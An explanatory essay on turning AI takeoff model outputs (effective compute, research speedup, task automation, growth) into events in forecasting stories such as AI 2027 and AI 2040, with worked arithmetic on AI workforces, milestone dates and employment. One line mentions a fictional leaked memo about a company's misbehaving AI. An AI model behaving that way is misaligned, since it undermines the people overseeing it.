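# Turning the outputs of AI takeoff models into concrete events in AI stories

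## What takeoff models calculate and what a story has to supply

An AI takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI could go from automating some human work to greatly exceeding people at almost all of it, and how that would affect research and the economy. It outputs curves and dates for abstract quantities. Forecasters have also written stories about the same period, in which companies launch products, governments react and people lose their jobs. Some build a takeoff model first, then work its results into the plot.

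Two long stories of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. In one ending the company races on, and in the other it slows down. The story's authors gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. In *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A and published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. Its authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

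*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the model that accompanies *AI 2027*, has one table row for March 2027. The row lists a milestone, the "superhuman coder", which is an AI that does the job of the best human coder on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It also gives a guess at how long human researchers alone would need to reach the next milestone (a 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise about four years) and a research speedup of 5. The row doesn't mention a company, a product name or staff, and *AI 2027* supplies all three. In the story, OpenBrain spends that month running 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3 and keeps its human engineers on to manage them. The speedup is the only number that the row and the story share, and the story changes it, with OpenBrain's algorithms improving 4 times as fast as they would without AI.

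That row contains only a few figures. Broader takeoff models also calculate effective compute, the fraction of tasks automated and the growth of the world economy.

### The four quantities

Effective compute is the computation that goes into training an AI system, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. The raw unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the adjusted unit is the effective FLOP. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote it as a product:

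effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Suppose that in one year algorithms become three times as efficient, chips deliver 1.25 times as many operations per dollar, and a company doubles its compute budget. Its effective compute then rises 7.5-fold, although it bought only 2.5 times as many operations.

Effective compute leaves out a lot because it is a single number. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* (2025), the paper on its own model, that the concept reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores both the supply and quality of data and the way an improvement can help more at one scale than at another. The AI Futures Project raised a more basic difficulty in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), which is that calling one algorithm twice as efficient as another requires a separate measure of what counts as equal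 capability. The group's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. The underlying model has changed little, because it calculates the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, set to a score of 161 and a growth rate of 15 points a year at the time of the update.

Davidson measures the fraction of tasks automated as a share of all cognitive tasks, including the cognitive part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's working out what is wrong with a pipe. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020, so a task that accounted for 1% of all earnings counts for 1%. AI can "readily perform" a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and would take an organisation less than a year once it made them a priority. AI can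 "readily automate" the task if there are also enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Both terms describe what AI can do, whether or not employers have used it that way.

The share of tasks AI can do is also different from the share of jobs it eliminates. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, turned Davidson's 20% of tasks into 20% of "all human jobs". AI that could do a fifth of everybody's tasks might not eliminate a single job. The set of tasks also varies between models. Epoch AI's covers all labour tasks in the economy, while the AI Futures Project's latest model tracks coding tasks at an AI company. A writer who takes "50% automated" from the wrong chart could put half the country out of work when the figure refers only to coding.

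Research speedup is the rate of research progress with AI divided by the rate without it. *AI 2027* calls this the AI R&D progress multiplier, and a value of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The ratio includes waiting time, such as the hours an experiment needs to run, but excludes growth in computing power, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of AI progress. If human researchers would have halved the cost of training a given model every year, a speedup of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the ideas run out.

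Research as a whole speeds up less than the researchers or the coding do. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they estimate that research overall becomes only 5 times faster, because experiments take as long as before and somebody has to decide what to try next. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a researcher's guess that overall R&D at present-day companies would run twice as fast when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, since R&D needs chips as well as labour. An engineer's remark that AI has made them ten times faster is therefore weak evidence that research is ten times faster.

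Gross world product (GWP) is the world's total economic output in a year, and models give its growth in percent per year. Davidson uses GDP growth to measure impact because output tends to go together with military power and technological progress. One of the metrics in the report is the time from 5% annual growth, somewhat above the recent 3%, to 20%, at which Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up. Davidson acknowledges that growth lags behind capability, so dangerous abilities could exist long before they show up in economic statistics. Growth can also stay limited even when capability is very high. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed, because cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs.

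### Four models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is dated, but later modellers kept much of its design. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces it to two sources, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which uses the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, and economists' models of automation. The main inputs are that training requirement, the growth of spending, hardware and software, and the gap in effective compute between AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI able to do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that the gap is 10,000-fold, and the model interpolates the requirements for the percentages in between. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, including some in hardware and software research, which makes effective compute rise faster. The headline output is the time from 20% to 100%, about three years, which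 implies that effective compute grows roughly 22-fold a year on average. With Davidson's original settings, the model put human-level AI at 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, models the economy in much more detail. Its first module turns investment in chips, factories and research into effective compute. The second divides that compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running the trained systems, which sets how many "digital workers" are available for each task. The third combines human labour, AI labour and capital into output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The results are yearly paths for automation, investment, consumption and growth. For example, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*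 pairs 40% of tasks automated with 12% annual GWP growth. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing GATE* that the model lets software replace people at every task without needing robots, and that it contains no technological progress outside AI. The oddest feature for a storyteller is that one benevolent planner makes all investment choices to maximise the value of everyone's consumption, and in the basic version this planner foresees the future perfectly. The modellers did this to avoid arbitrary choices about market structure, but it also means that GATE has no companies that could launch a product or go bankrupt.

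Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is narrower and does not model tasks across the economy or GWP. It assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the remaining milestones would take with no growth in training compute. Its inputs are mostly judgements about how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much the AI at each milestone would speed up research (by factors of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000). A simulation divides the human time by a speedup that rises along the way, so the four years humans would need after the superhuman coder shrink to about four months. It produces probability distributions for dates, with a median of April 2028 for superintelligence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

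The AI Futures Model replaced it that month. It uses projections of the leading AI company's computing power and research staff to calculate how effective compute, coding automation and research speedup change together over time. It runs in three stages. AI first automates coding, up to the Automated Coder, the milestone at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third stage AI improves itself, and outcomes range from a takeoff lasting months to a fizzle that needs more chips to restart. The main output is AI's ability to automate and accelerate software research. The model calculates general-capability milestones only "very roughly", and it doesn't cover the automation of hardware research or the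 wider economy.

Its weak point was the date of the Automated Coder, which rested on extrapolating time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the model and found that the one governing whether the time-horizon trend speeds up could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. The August 2026 revision added two other ways of estimating the date, one from measured coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work because of AI) and one from company revenue. It also added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training runs. The revision states that its forecasts hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the standard forecast no longer applies once a government in a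 story steps in.

### What an event needs

A story needs someone to carry out its events, but a takeoff model has at most a "leading project". *AI 2027* invents a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its rivals three to nine months behind.

A story also has to pick one month from the range of dates a model gives. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Even a firm date for a capability would not determine when an event happens, because companies choose when to release products. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March 2027, but the research speedup doesn't determine how long the company waits to sell anything based on it. It waits until July, when it launches a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini.

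Characters' decisions depend even less on the model's numbers. In February 2027 of the story, Chinese spies steal the previous system, Agent-2, and the President responds with cyberattacks but does not nationalise OpenBrain. Effective compute that morning would have been the same if the President had nationalised it. Writers also choose how the public reacts. By July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. In late 2026, the story places a 10,000-person protest in Washington beside a panel of statistics that includes $35 billion of OpenBrain revenue and 38 gigawatts of AI power demand, so the crowd size looks as well supported as the power figure.

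### Computed, estimated and invented details

It helps to sort a story's details by where they come from. A computed detail follows from a model output by arithmetic or by definition. In the early 2026 section of *AI 2027*, for example, an AI system makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast, and the narrator remarks that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole that system. The second figure follows directly from the first.

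An estimated detail needs something from outside the model, either a measured relationship or a judgement that the author states. A footnote to the March 2027 passage converts the fourfold speedup of algorithms into a "roughly 2x" speedup of AI progress overall, because algorithms and computing power have each contributed about half of progress historically. Averaging 4 for algorithms and 1 for computing power gives 2.5, which the footnote rounds down to 2. A different historical split would change the overall estimate but not the fourfold speedup.

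A detail is invented if the model's numbers fit its opposite equally well. In *AI 2027*, for example, a whistleblower leaks a memo about OpenBrain's misbehaving AI to the *New York Times* in October 2027. If the memo had never leaked, every speedup and milestone date up to that point could stay the same.

These labels record where a detail comes from and are a poor guide to how likely it is. The figure of 200,000 copies of Agent-3 is computed from OpenBrain's computing power, the 6% of it that the company uses to run Agent-3, and the computing power each copy needs. But the 6% and the requirement per copy are guesses, so the result is no more reliable than they are. An invented detail, such as some public opposition to AI, can be almost certain. Inventions can also have consequences that a careful author has to compute. Once China has Agent-2, Chinese research has to speed up, and the size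 of that speedup affects every later statement about the American lead.

### Drift and forecast error

A story can conflict with its own model or with the world. Drift is a mismatch between what an event in the story implies and what the story's model gives. The speedup of 4 where the table has 5 is a small example. A larger one is the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027 in the racing ending, four months before the forecast's median. That date is still well inside the 80% interval, so the ending is somewhat fast but doesn't contradict the forecast.

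Forecast error is a mismatch between the story and what happens. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That figure would be the same even if every event in the story had followed exactly from the model. An invented detail cannot drift from the model, because the model is compatible with it whether it is true or false, but it can still be wrong about the world. *AI 2027* has the Chinese leadership begin nationalising the country's AI research in mid-2026, and the authors found no sign of this when they checked.

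Revised models can also cause confusion. With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model puts the superhuman coder at December 2031, almost five years later than the story does. This gap reflects a change in the authors' views, not drift, because the story was written before that model existed. *AI 2040* needs separate handling because it is a recommendation, and governments ignoring it would not make it a failed forecast. Its baseline, the claim that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody stepped in, can be tested more directly against events.

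## From compute and coding speed to laboratory milestones

Arithmetic is most useful to a writer for events inside the AI company. The writer can use the company's computing power to work out how many AI workers it runs, and its research speedup to estimate when the next system arrives. These calculations are short, but nearly all of them need at least one guessed number, and most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

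### Compute to workforce

The number of copies of a model that an AI company can run depends on how many chips it sets aside for running AIs rather than training them, how much computing power each copy needs, and how fast each copy works.

Dean (2025) made this calculation for *AI 2027* in *Compute Forecast*, measuring computing power in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In the forecast, the leading company has about 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and uses 6% of them, about 400,000, to run AIs that do research.

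The speed at which chips read their memory limits these copies more than raw processing power does. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the whole model from memory, along with a cache of the text so far. Dean assumes that by 2027 the company has designed its own chip for this job, with the processing power of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200. The 400,000 H100-equivalents then become 4,000 of the new chips.

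The company can use those chips to run many slow copies of the model or fewer fast ones. For example, it might have 1,000 chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which fills 5 terabytes of memory. If every chip holds the whole model and runs as many copies as fit, the company gets 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If groups of ten chips share the model and each group runs only ten copies, it gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but total output drops from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

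Dean acknowledges speculating about the mix of copies and speed the company would choose, and settles on 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, about 20 times the speed of human thought. The chips can support that mix. If four chips share each instance of the model and serve 300 copies, producing one token for every copy requires reading 5 terabytes of model weights and about 7.5 terabytes of cache, which four chips can do 230 times per second.

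*AI 2027* uses a different mix of copies and speed. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 run at 30 times the speed of human thought, but the product is 6 million either way. In September the story has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, a product of 15 million, and Dean's figures for that quarter give nearly 16 million. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explained that this part of the story stays so close to its forecast because the team did much of the compute forecast early and "basically just ported" it into the story. The takeoff forecast came later and mainly influenced the spacing of the milestones.

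Converting copies into equivalent human coders is a further step, and the story gives two inconsistent ratios for it. The main text equates the 200,000 copies with 50,000 coders, each as good as the best human coder and working at 30 times normal speed, which means four copies per coder. The footnote to that passage uses roughly eight copies per coder, which would make about 25,000 coders.

The figure also comes partly from the definition of the milestone, which sets the rough size of the workforce whatever chips the company has. Kokotajlo and Lifland require that the company be able to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. Each must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A workforce of 50,000 is large enough for a company with up to about 1,700 researchers, and 25,000 is enough for up to about 800.

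Workforce figures also go out of date quickly. A smaller model lets the same chips run more copies, and Dean expects the company's most intelligent model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027. Newer chips also increase the number of copies. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's research index, *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A writer who had scaled the workforce with computing capacity alone would have ended that year with little more than half the workers the chips could run.

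### Why so large a workforce gives a speedup of only 4

Fifty thousand top coders working at 30 times human speed amount to 1.5 million working at normal speed. But in the story, OpenBrain's algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as they would without AI, because of "bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor".

Experiments are the main bottleneck, since they take as long to run as before, however fast Agent-3 writes the code. In Dean's budget, the share of compute for experiments therefore rises from 14% in the first quarter of 2027 to 35% in the last, while the share for running AI researchers stays at 6% all year. Dean reasons that running more AI researchers would add labour the company already has plenty of and take chips from experiments, which are short of them.

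Diminishing returns affect both the number of workers and their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that having 30 times as many researchers would make research only about 3 times as fast, because some steps have to happen in order. The newer AI Futures Model makes a similar assumption about coding. In a December 2025 note to the AI Futures Project's announcement of the model, Kokotajlo described the relationship as roughly a square root, so having 100 times as many coders helps about as much as making each coder 10 times as fast.

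A worker who thinks 30 times as fast gets a thirtieth as much computing per hour of thought, which offsets some of the gain in speed. To estimate this loss, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current pace with a tenth of the compute. They lowered this to 40%, because research at leading AI companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times the speed at 22% of the pace gives a speedup of about 7. If they had kept the poll's 60%, a similar extrapolation would have given about 47% of the pace and a speedup of about 14. Their judgement about how far to adjust the poll result therefore roughly halved the estimated speedup.

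That calculation speeds up the entire research staff. A superhuman coder only codes, and for that case Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied several smaller effects together:

| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Estimated change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting fewer chips on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
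| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots, because all the coders are copies of one another | 0.8 to 1 times |

The product is about 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5. All the gains in the table come from getting more out of a fixed supply of chips. The gain in the first row comes from letting a company's most important team use all the chips once coding takes almost no time. Companies normally split their chips among several teams because any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code.

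Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge a serious weakness in the method. When they extended it to the next milestone, an AI that can do all of a top researcher's work, it gave a speedup of 417. They considered that too high and used 25 instead, based on two other estimates that drew on surveys of researchers. Such a large overshoot makes it hard to put much trust in the method's estimate for the earlier milestone. The story's figure of 4 is an estimate, and 3.5 or 9 would have fitted the evidence about as well.

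### Coding uplift to research speedup

A writer who has a figure for coding uplift, but no detailed picture of the company's research, can use a simpler calculation. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time without AI, and coding takes up a share *s* of it. If AI makes coding *u* times as fast, the coding shrinks to *s/u* and everything else still takes 1 − *s*. The research speedup is the old time divided by the new:

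research speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/u)

If coding takes half of research time and AI makes coding four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, a speedup of 1.6. Even infinitely fast coding would leave the other half unchanged, so the speedup can't exceed 2.

| Coding's share of research time | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 20 | Uplift of 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
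| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |

Once coding uplift passes about 20, the pace of research depends far more on the share of time spent on coding than on the uplift. A story in which research speeds up dramatically because coders go from 20 to 100 times human speed needs further explanation.

The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. It is also a common objection to large research speedups. Under the law, Kokotajlo and Lifland's hundredfold coding speedup produces their fivefold research speedup only if coding takes up about 81% of research time. They reply that the law doesn't apply, because AI can change what researchers do as well as how fast they do it. For example, an AI might write code no faster than people but choose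 much better experiments. Even if coding took half of all research time, this AI could more than double progress, because researchers would learn more from each experiment.

The reply is partly right, because the formula assumes a fixed way of working and a laboratory could change how it works. But the example is about choosing experiments, and a superhuman coder may not be especially good at that. For an AI that mainly codes, a speedup above the ceiling depends on the savings in the earlier table, such as smaller experiments and fewer failed runs. Anyone who doubts those savings has reason to stay close to the formula's estimate.

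Scarce compute can also make the speedup smaller than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that each experiment runs for as long as it did before, which holds only if chips are free when the code is ready. A team that works 1.6 times as fast wants to run 1.6 times as many experiments a week. If its chips were already busy around the clock, it has to queue the extra experiments or shrink them.

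Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the extreme case:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is how efficient algorithms already are, *E* is the compute spent on experiments, *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* measures the returns to experiment compute. The equation has no term for labour, so extra coders add nothing, and research speeds up by a factor of exactly 1 whatever the coding uplift. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and made it partly to keep the mathematics simple. It greatly affects a story in which chips run short. When they used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows towards the end of the decade, they projected that AIs able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

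In an appendix they add labour, with a weight of about 0.67 against 0.33 for experiment compute. This gives a middle case. If the 1.6 from the formula measures how much more the researchers get done with the same supply of chips, and *λ* is 1, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.6^0.67, or about 1.37. A fourfold uplift for the coders therefore speeds up the laboratory's progress by a little more than a third.

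Even that gain fades in this model if the uplift stops growing. As ideas get harder to find, algorithms improve at a steady rate only while the inputs keep growing. A one-off jump in labour therefore speeds up progress for a while, then growth returns towards its old rate. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that it had overlooked this effect in the model behind *AI 2027*'s forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In that model, a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency for good. Correcting this, and lowering the speedups expected from AIs that fall short of a superhuman coder, moved the forecast about two years later. Including experiment compute as an input added about another year.

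### Research speedup to dates

The next conversion, from a speedup to a date, requires an estimate of *H*, the time human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help. At a constant speedup of 25, 19 years of human work would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the speedup rises along the way because each improvement produces a better AI researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it rises geometrically. Every tenth of the gap that the company crosses multiplies the speedup by the same factor. If the speedup goes from *m₀* at the start to *m₁* at the end, then after crossing a fraction *x* of the gap it stands at *m₀(m₁/m₀)^x*. Each small piece of the gap takes its share of *H* divided by the speedup at that point, and adding up all the pieces gives:

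time in years = (H/m₀) × (1 − m₀/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

The first factor is the time the step would take if the speedup stayed at its starting value, and the rest of the formula shortens that time to account for the rise. For *H* = 19 and a speedup that rises from 25 to 250, the first factor is 0.76 years and the rest is 0.9/2.303, or 0.39, so the step takes 0.30 years, about 3.6 months. For *H* = 95 and a speedup that rises from 250 to 2,000, the step takes 0.16 years, about 1.9 months.

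The *AI 2027* forecast ends with three steps. The first goes from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. The second leads to the superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at AI research, and the third leads to superintelligence.

| Step | Human-only years | Speedup | Formula | Median in the published simulation |
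|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.5 | 5 to 25 | 4.2 months | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 0.16 years (1.9 months) |

The 3.5-year figure in the first row comes from the story's summary of the forecast. It is slightly lower than the forecast's four years because it accounts for the 15% chance of no gap.

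The formula simplifies the simulation by using only the middle value of *H*. The simulation draws *H* at random from very wide ranges, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the second step and 2.4 to 1,000,000 years for the third. The formula also does fairly well away from the middle value, converting 2.3 years to about two weeks and 380 years to about six years. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the upper end of the simulated range for the second step as 56 years. That contradicts their summary table, which puts the 90th percentile for reaching the superintelligent AI researcher in 2034, so 56 may be a slip for 5.6. Both the formula and the simulation treat the speedups as certain.

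A writer who dates each milestone by adding the median gap to the previous date will end up with earlier dates than the forecast's. The medians for the three steps in the table add up to just under ten months, which would put superintelligence around the start of 2028 if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The simulation's median is April 2028. Each step has a small chance of taking many years, and a delay in any step delays the end, so the median total time is longer than the sum of the medians.

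The geometric rise also affects where events fall between milestones. During the 3.6 months of the second step, the speedup rises from 25 to 250. Halfway through that time, the speedup is only about 45 and the company has crossed about a quarter of the gap. The company reaches the midpoint of the gap when three-quarters of the time has passed. Characters who expected steady progress would think the project was behind schedule until the last few weeks.

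A different path between the same two speedups would change the date. If the speedup rose by equal amounts instead of equal factors, the second step would take 2.3 months. The AI Futures Project's earlier model for dating the superhuman coder used a similar geometric path to fill in the speedups between the present and that milestone. In December 2025 the group reported that these intermediate speedups were much too high by the standards of its new model. A bug caused about half of the difference, and an optimistic choice of path caused the rest.

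*H* is the weakest input, because nobody has watched humans cross these gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the 19 years from two guesses. They assumed that an AI as good as the company's median researcher would arrive after ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that humans would need five more years to get from there to the superhuman AI researcher. That raises the total by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is by definition twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If the second guess had been ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would have given 60 years instead of 19, and the step would take 11 months instead of 3.6.

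### Coding uplift to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project now uses the Automated Coder, in place of the superhuman coder, as its main coding milestone. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's definition is more exact. A present-day company with the AI and no human coders would have to work as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI, and the AIs may use 5% of the company's compute. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which has to be far faster and more numerous than the people it replaces.

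No one can observe this condition directly, so the modellers tie it to three measurable quantities: time horizon, coding uplift and the leading company's revenue. Time horizon came first, but nobody knows how long it would have to be, or whether any finite length would be enough. The AI Futures Project gives coding uplift the most weight because the level that corresponds to the milestone is clearer and the trend looks closer to a plain exponential.

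Kokotajlo's version from August 2026 needs only three numbers. Coding uplift is now 2, uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. The calculation subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so only the excess measures what AI contributes. That excess is 1 today and has to reach 19:

time = 5 months × log₂(19/1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

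Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028.

The uplift for AIs that are supposed only to match the human coders is set as high as 20 because coding tasks vary widely in difficulty. AIs can't replace the whole staff until they can do the hardest tasks, and by then they have long been much faster than people at the easy ones. The full AI Futures Model calculates the required uplift from the spread of task difficulty, and with median settings gets 32. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure because the model ignores the possibility that AIs could complete some tasks less efficiently than people do.

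The result depends more on some inputs than on others. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The doubling time matters more. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which would mean that the excess above 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered a model that was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5, partly out of deference to colleagues. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait would be 15 months. Present-day uplift could make the largest difference. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. Starting from that figure, the milestone would be more than 44 months away, in spring 2030.

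In the full model, unlike in this simple trend, the doubling time shortens as the milestone gets closer, and effective compute grows faster or slower depending on the supply of chips and researchers and on how much AI helps. The results are still similar to the simple trend's, and all three anchors give similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident, because he set the parameters without first working out what dates they would give. But it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing uplift parameters.

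A story can derive a May 2028 date for the Automated Coder from stated inputs, but the milestone doesn't imply that engineers are laid off. It is defined by which of two extremes a company would prefer, all AIs and no engineers or all engineers and no AI, and a real company can have both. People working with AIs may still produce more than AIs alone, which would give the company a reason to keep its engineers after the milestone. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps people on even though it has the superhuman coder, which is a more demanding milestone. In June 2027, the people still at work mostly give high-level feedback and struggle to keep up with the results, but research would slow by half without them.

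## From automated tasks to layoffs, revenue and economic growth

Milestones inside an AI company depend mostly on its chips and researchers, but layoffs and economic growth also depend on other employers, their customers and their workers. A writer who starts from the fraction of tasks automated therefore has four more steps to fill in, and each needs its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption it needs |
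|---|---|
| AI can do a task, so firms use it | AI costs less or works better than people, even after the cost of checking it, and neither the law nor customers object |
| Firms use it, so each unit of output takes less labour | Workers don't spend the time they save on checking, new tasks or higher quality |
| Each unit takes less labour, so employment changes | How far prices fall, and how much more customers then buy |
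| Work moves from people to AI, so the economy grows | Displaced workers find other useful work, and investors supply enough chips and machines |

### From capability to use

Effective compute is a poor guide to whether an employer will switch to AI. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), that depends on the cost of AI relative to labour, the quality of its output, regulation, consumer preferences and how routine the task is. The usual measures of how "exposed" jobs are to AI cover only capability. An article in The Argument gives the best-known example, a 2023 OpenAI paper which found that 80% of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

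*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, distinguishes what AI can do from how much people use it. Weighting each task by its share of all pay in 2024, the paper estimates that AI affected 14% of labour tasks in mid-2026. It assumes that people used AI for 10% of the instances of those tasks, where an instance is doing the task once, such as reviewing one contract. Multiplying the two percentages gives 1.4% of the economy's labour. A story that treated the 14% as work already done by AI would overstate the amount tenfold.

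Surveys of firms can mislead in a similar way. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, but they chose a lower number because those firms use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time.

AI use also has to reduce the labour needed for each unit of output. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the same model, describes a nurse whose hospital lets AI chart patients' vital signs and order supplies. The nurse then spends more time talking with patients and takes on new work, such as checking how well an AI triages them. The ward may need as many nurses as before, even though AI has automated part of the job.

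### Why the same automation can mean layoffs or hiring

Suppose AI takes over 20% of the work in an industry at negligible cost, so that each unit of output needs 0.8 times as much human labour. Suppose also that the price falls in step, to 0.8 of its old level. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant *e*, sales rise to 0.8^(−e) times their old level. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by the number of units:

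employment = 0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 0.8^(1 − e)

If *e* is 0.5, employment falls by about 10.6%. If *e* is 1.5, the same AI doing the same work raises employment by about 11.8%. An industry with 100,000 workers would lose about 10,600 jobs in the first case and add about 11,800 in the second.

The assumption about prices matters as much as the elasticity. Prices fall by the full 20% only if competition forces firms to pass on their savings, and either labour is the industry's only cost or its other costs fall as much. If labour makes up half of costs and nothing else gets cheaper, the price falls by only 10%, even if firms pass on all their savings.

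| Change in price | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 20%, in step with labour | −11% | +12% |
| Falls 10%, because labour is half of costs | −16% | −6% |
| Stays the same, because firms keep the savings | −20% | −20% |

In the middle row, *e* would have to exceed about 2.1 for the industry to hire. Slow adoption shrinks the effect in every row. If firms used AI for only a tenth of the work it could do, AI would do 2% of the industry's work instead of 20%, and employment in the top row would rise or fall by about 1%.

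The rule that jobs grow when *e* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1 comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), which uses it to explain why manufacturing industries first gained workers from automation and later lost them. During the nineteenth century, output per American cotton textile worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. By the second half of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade caused some of the losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing to technology and changing demand.

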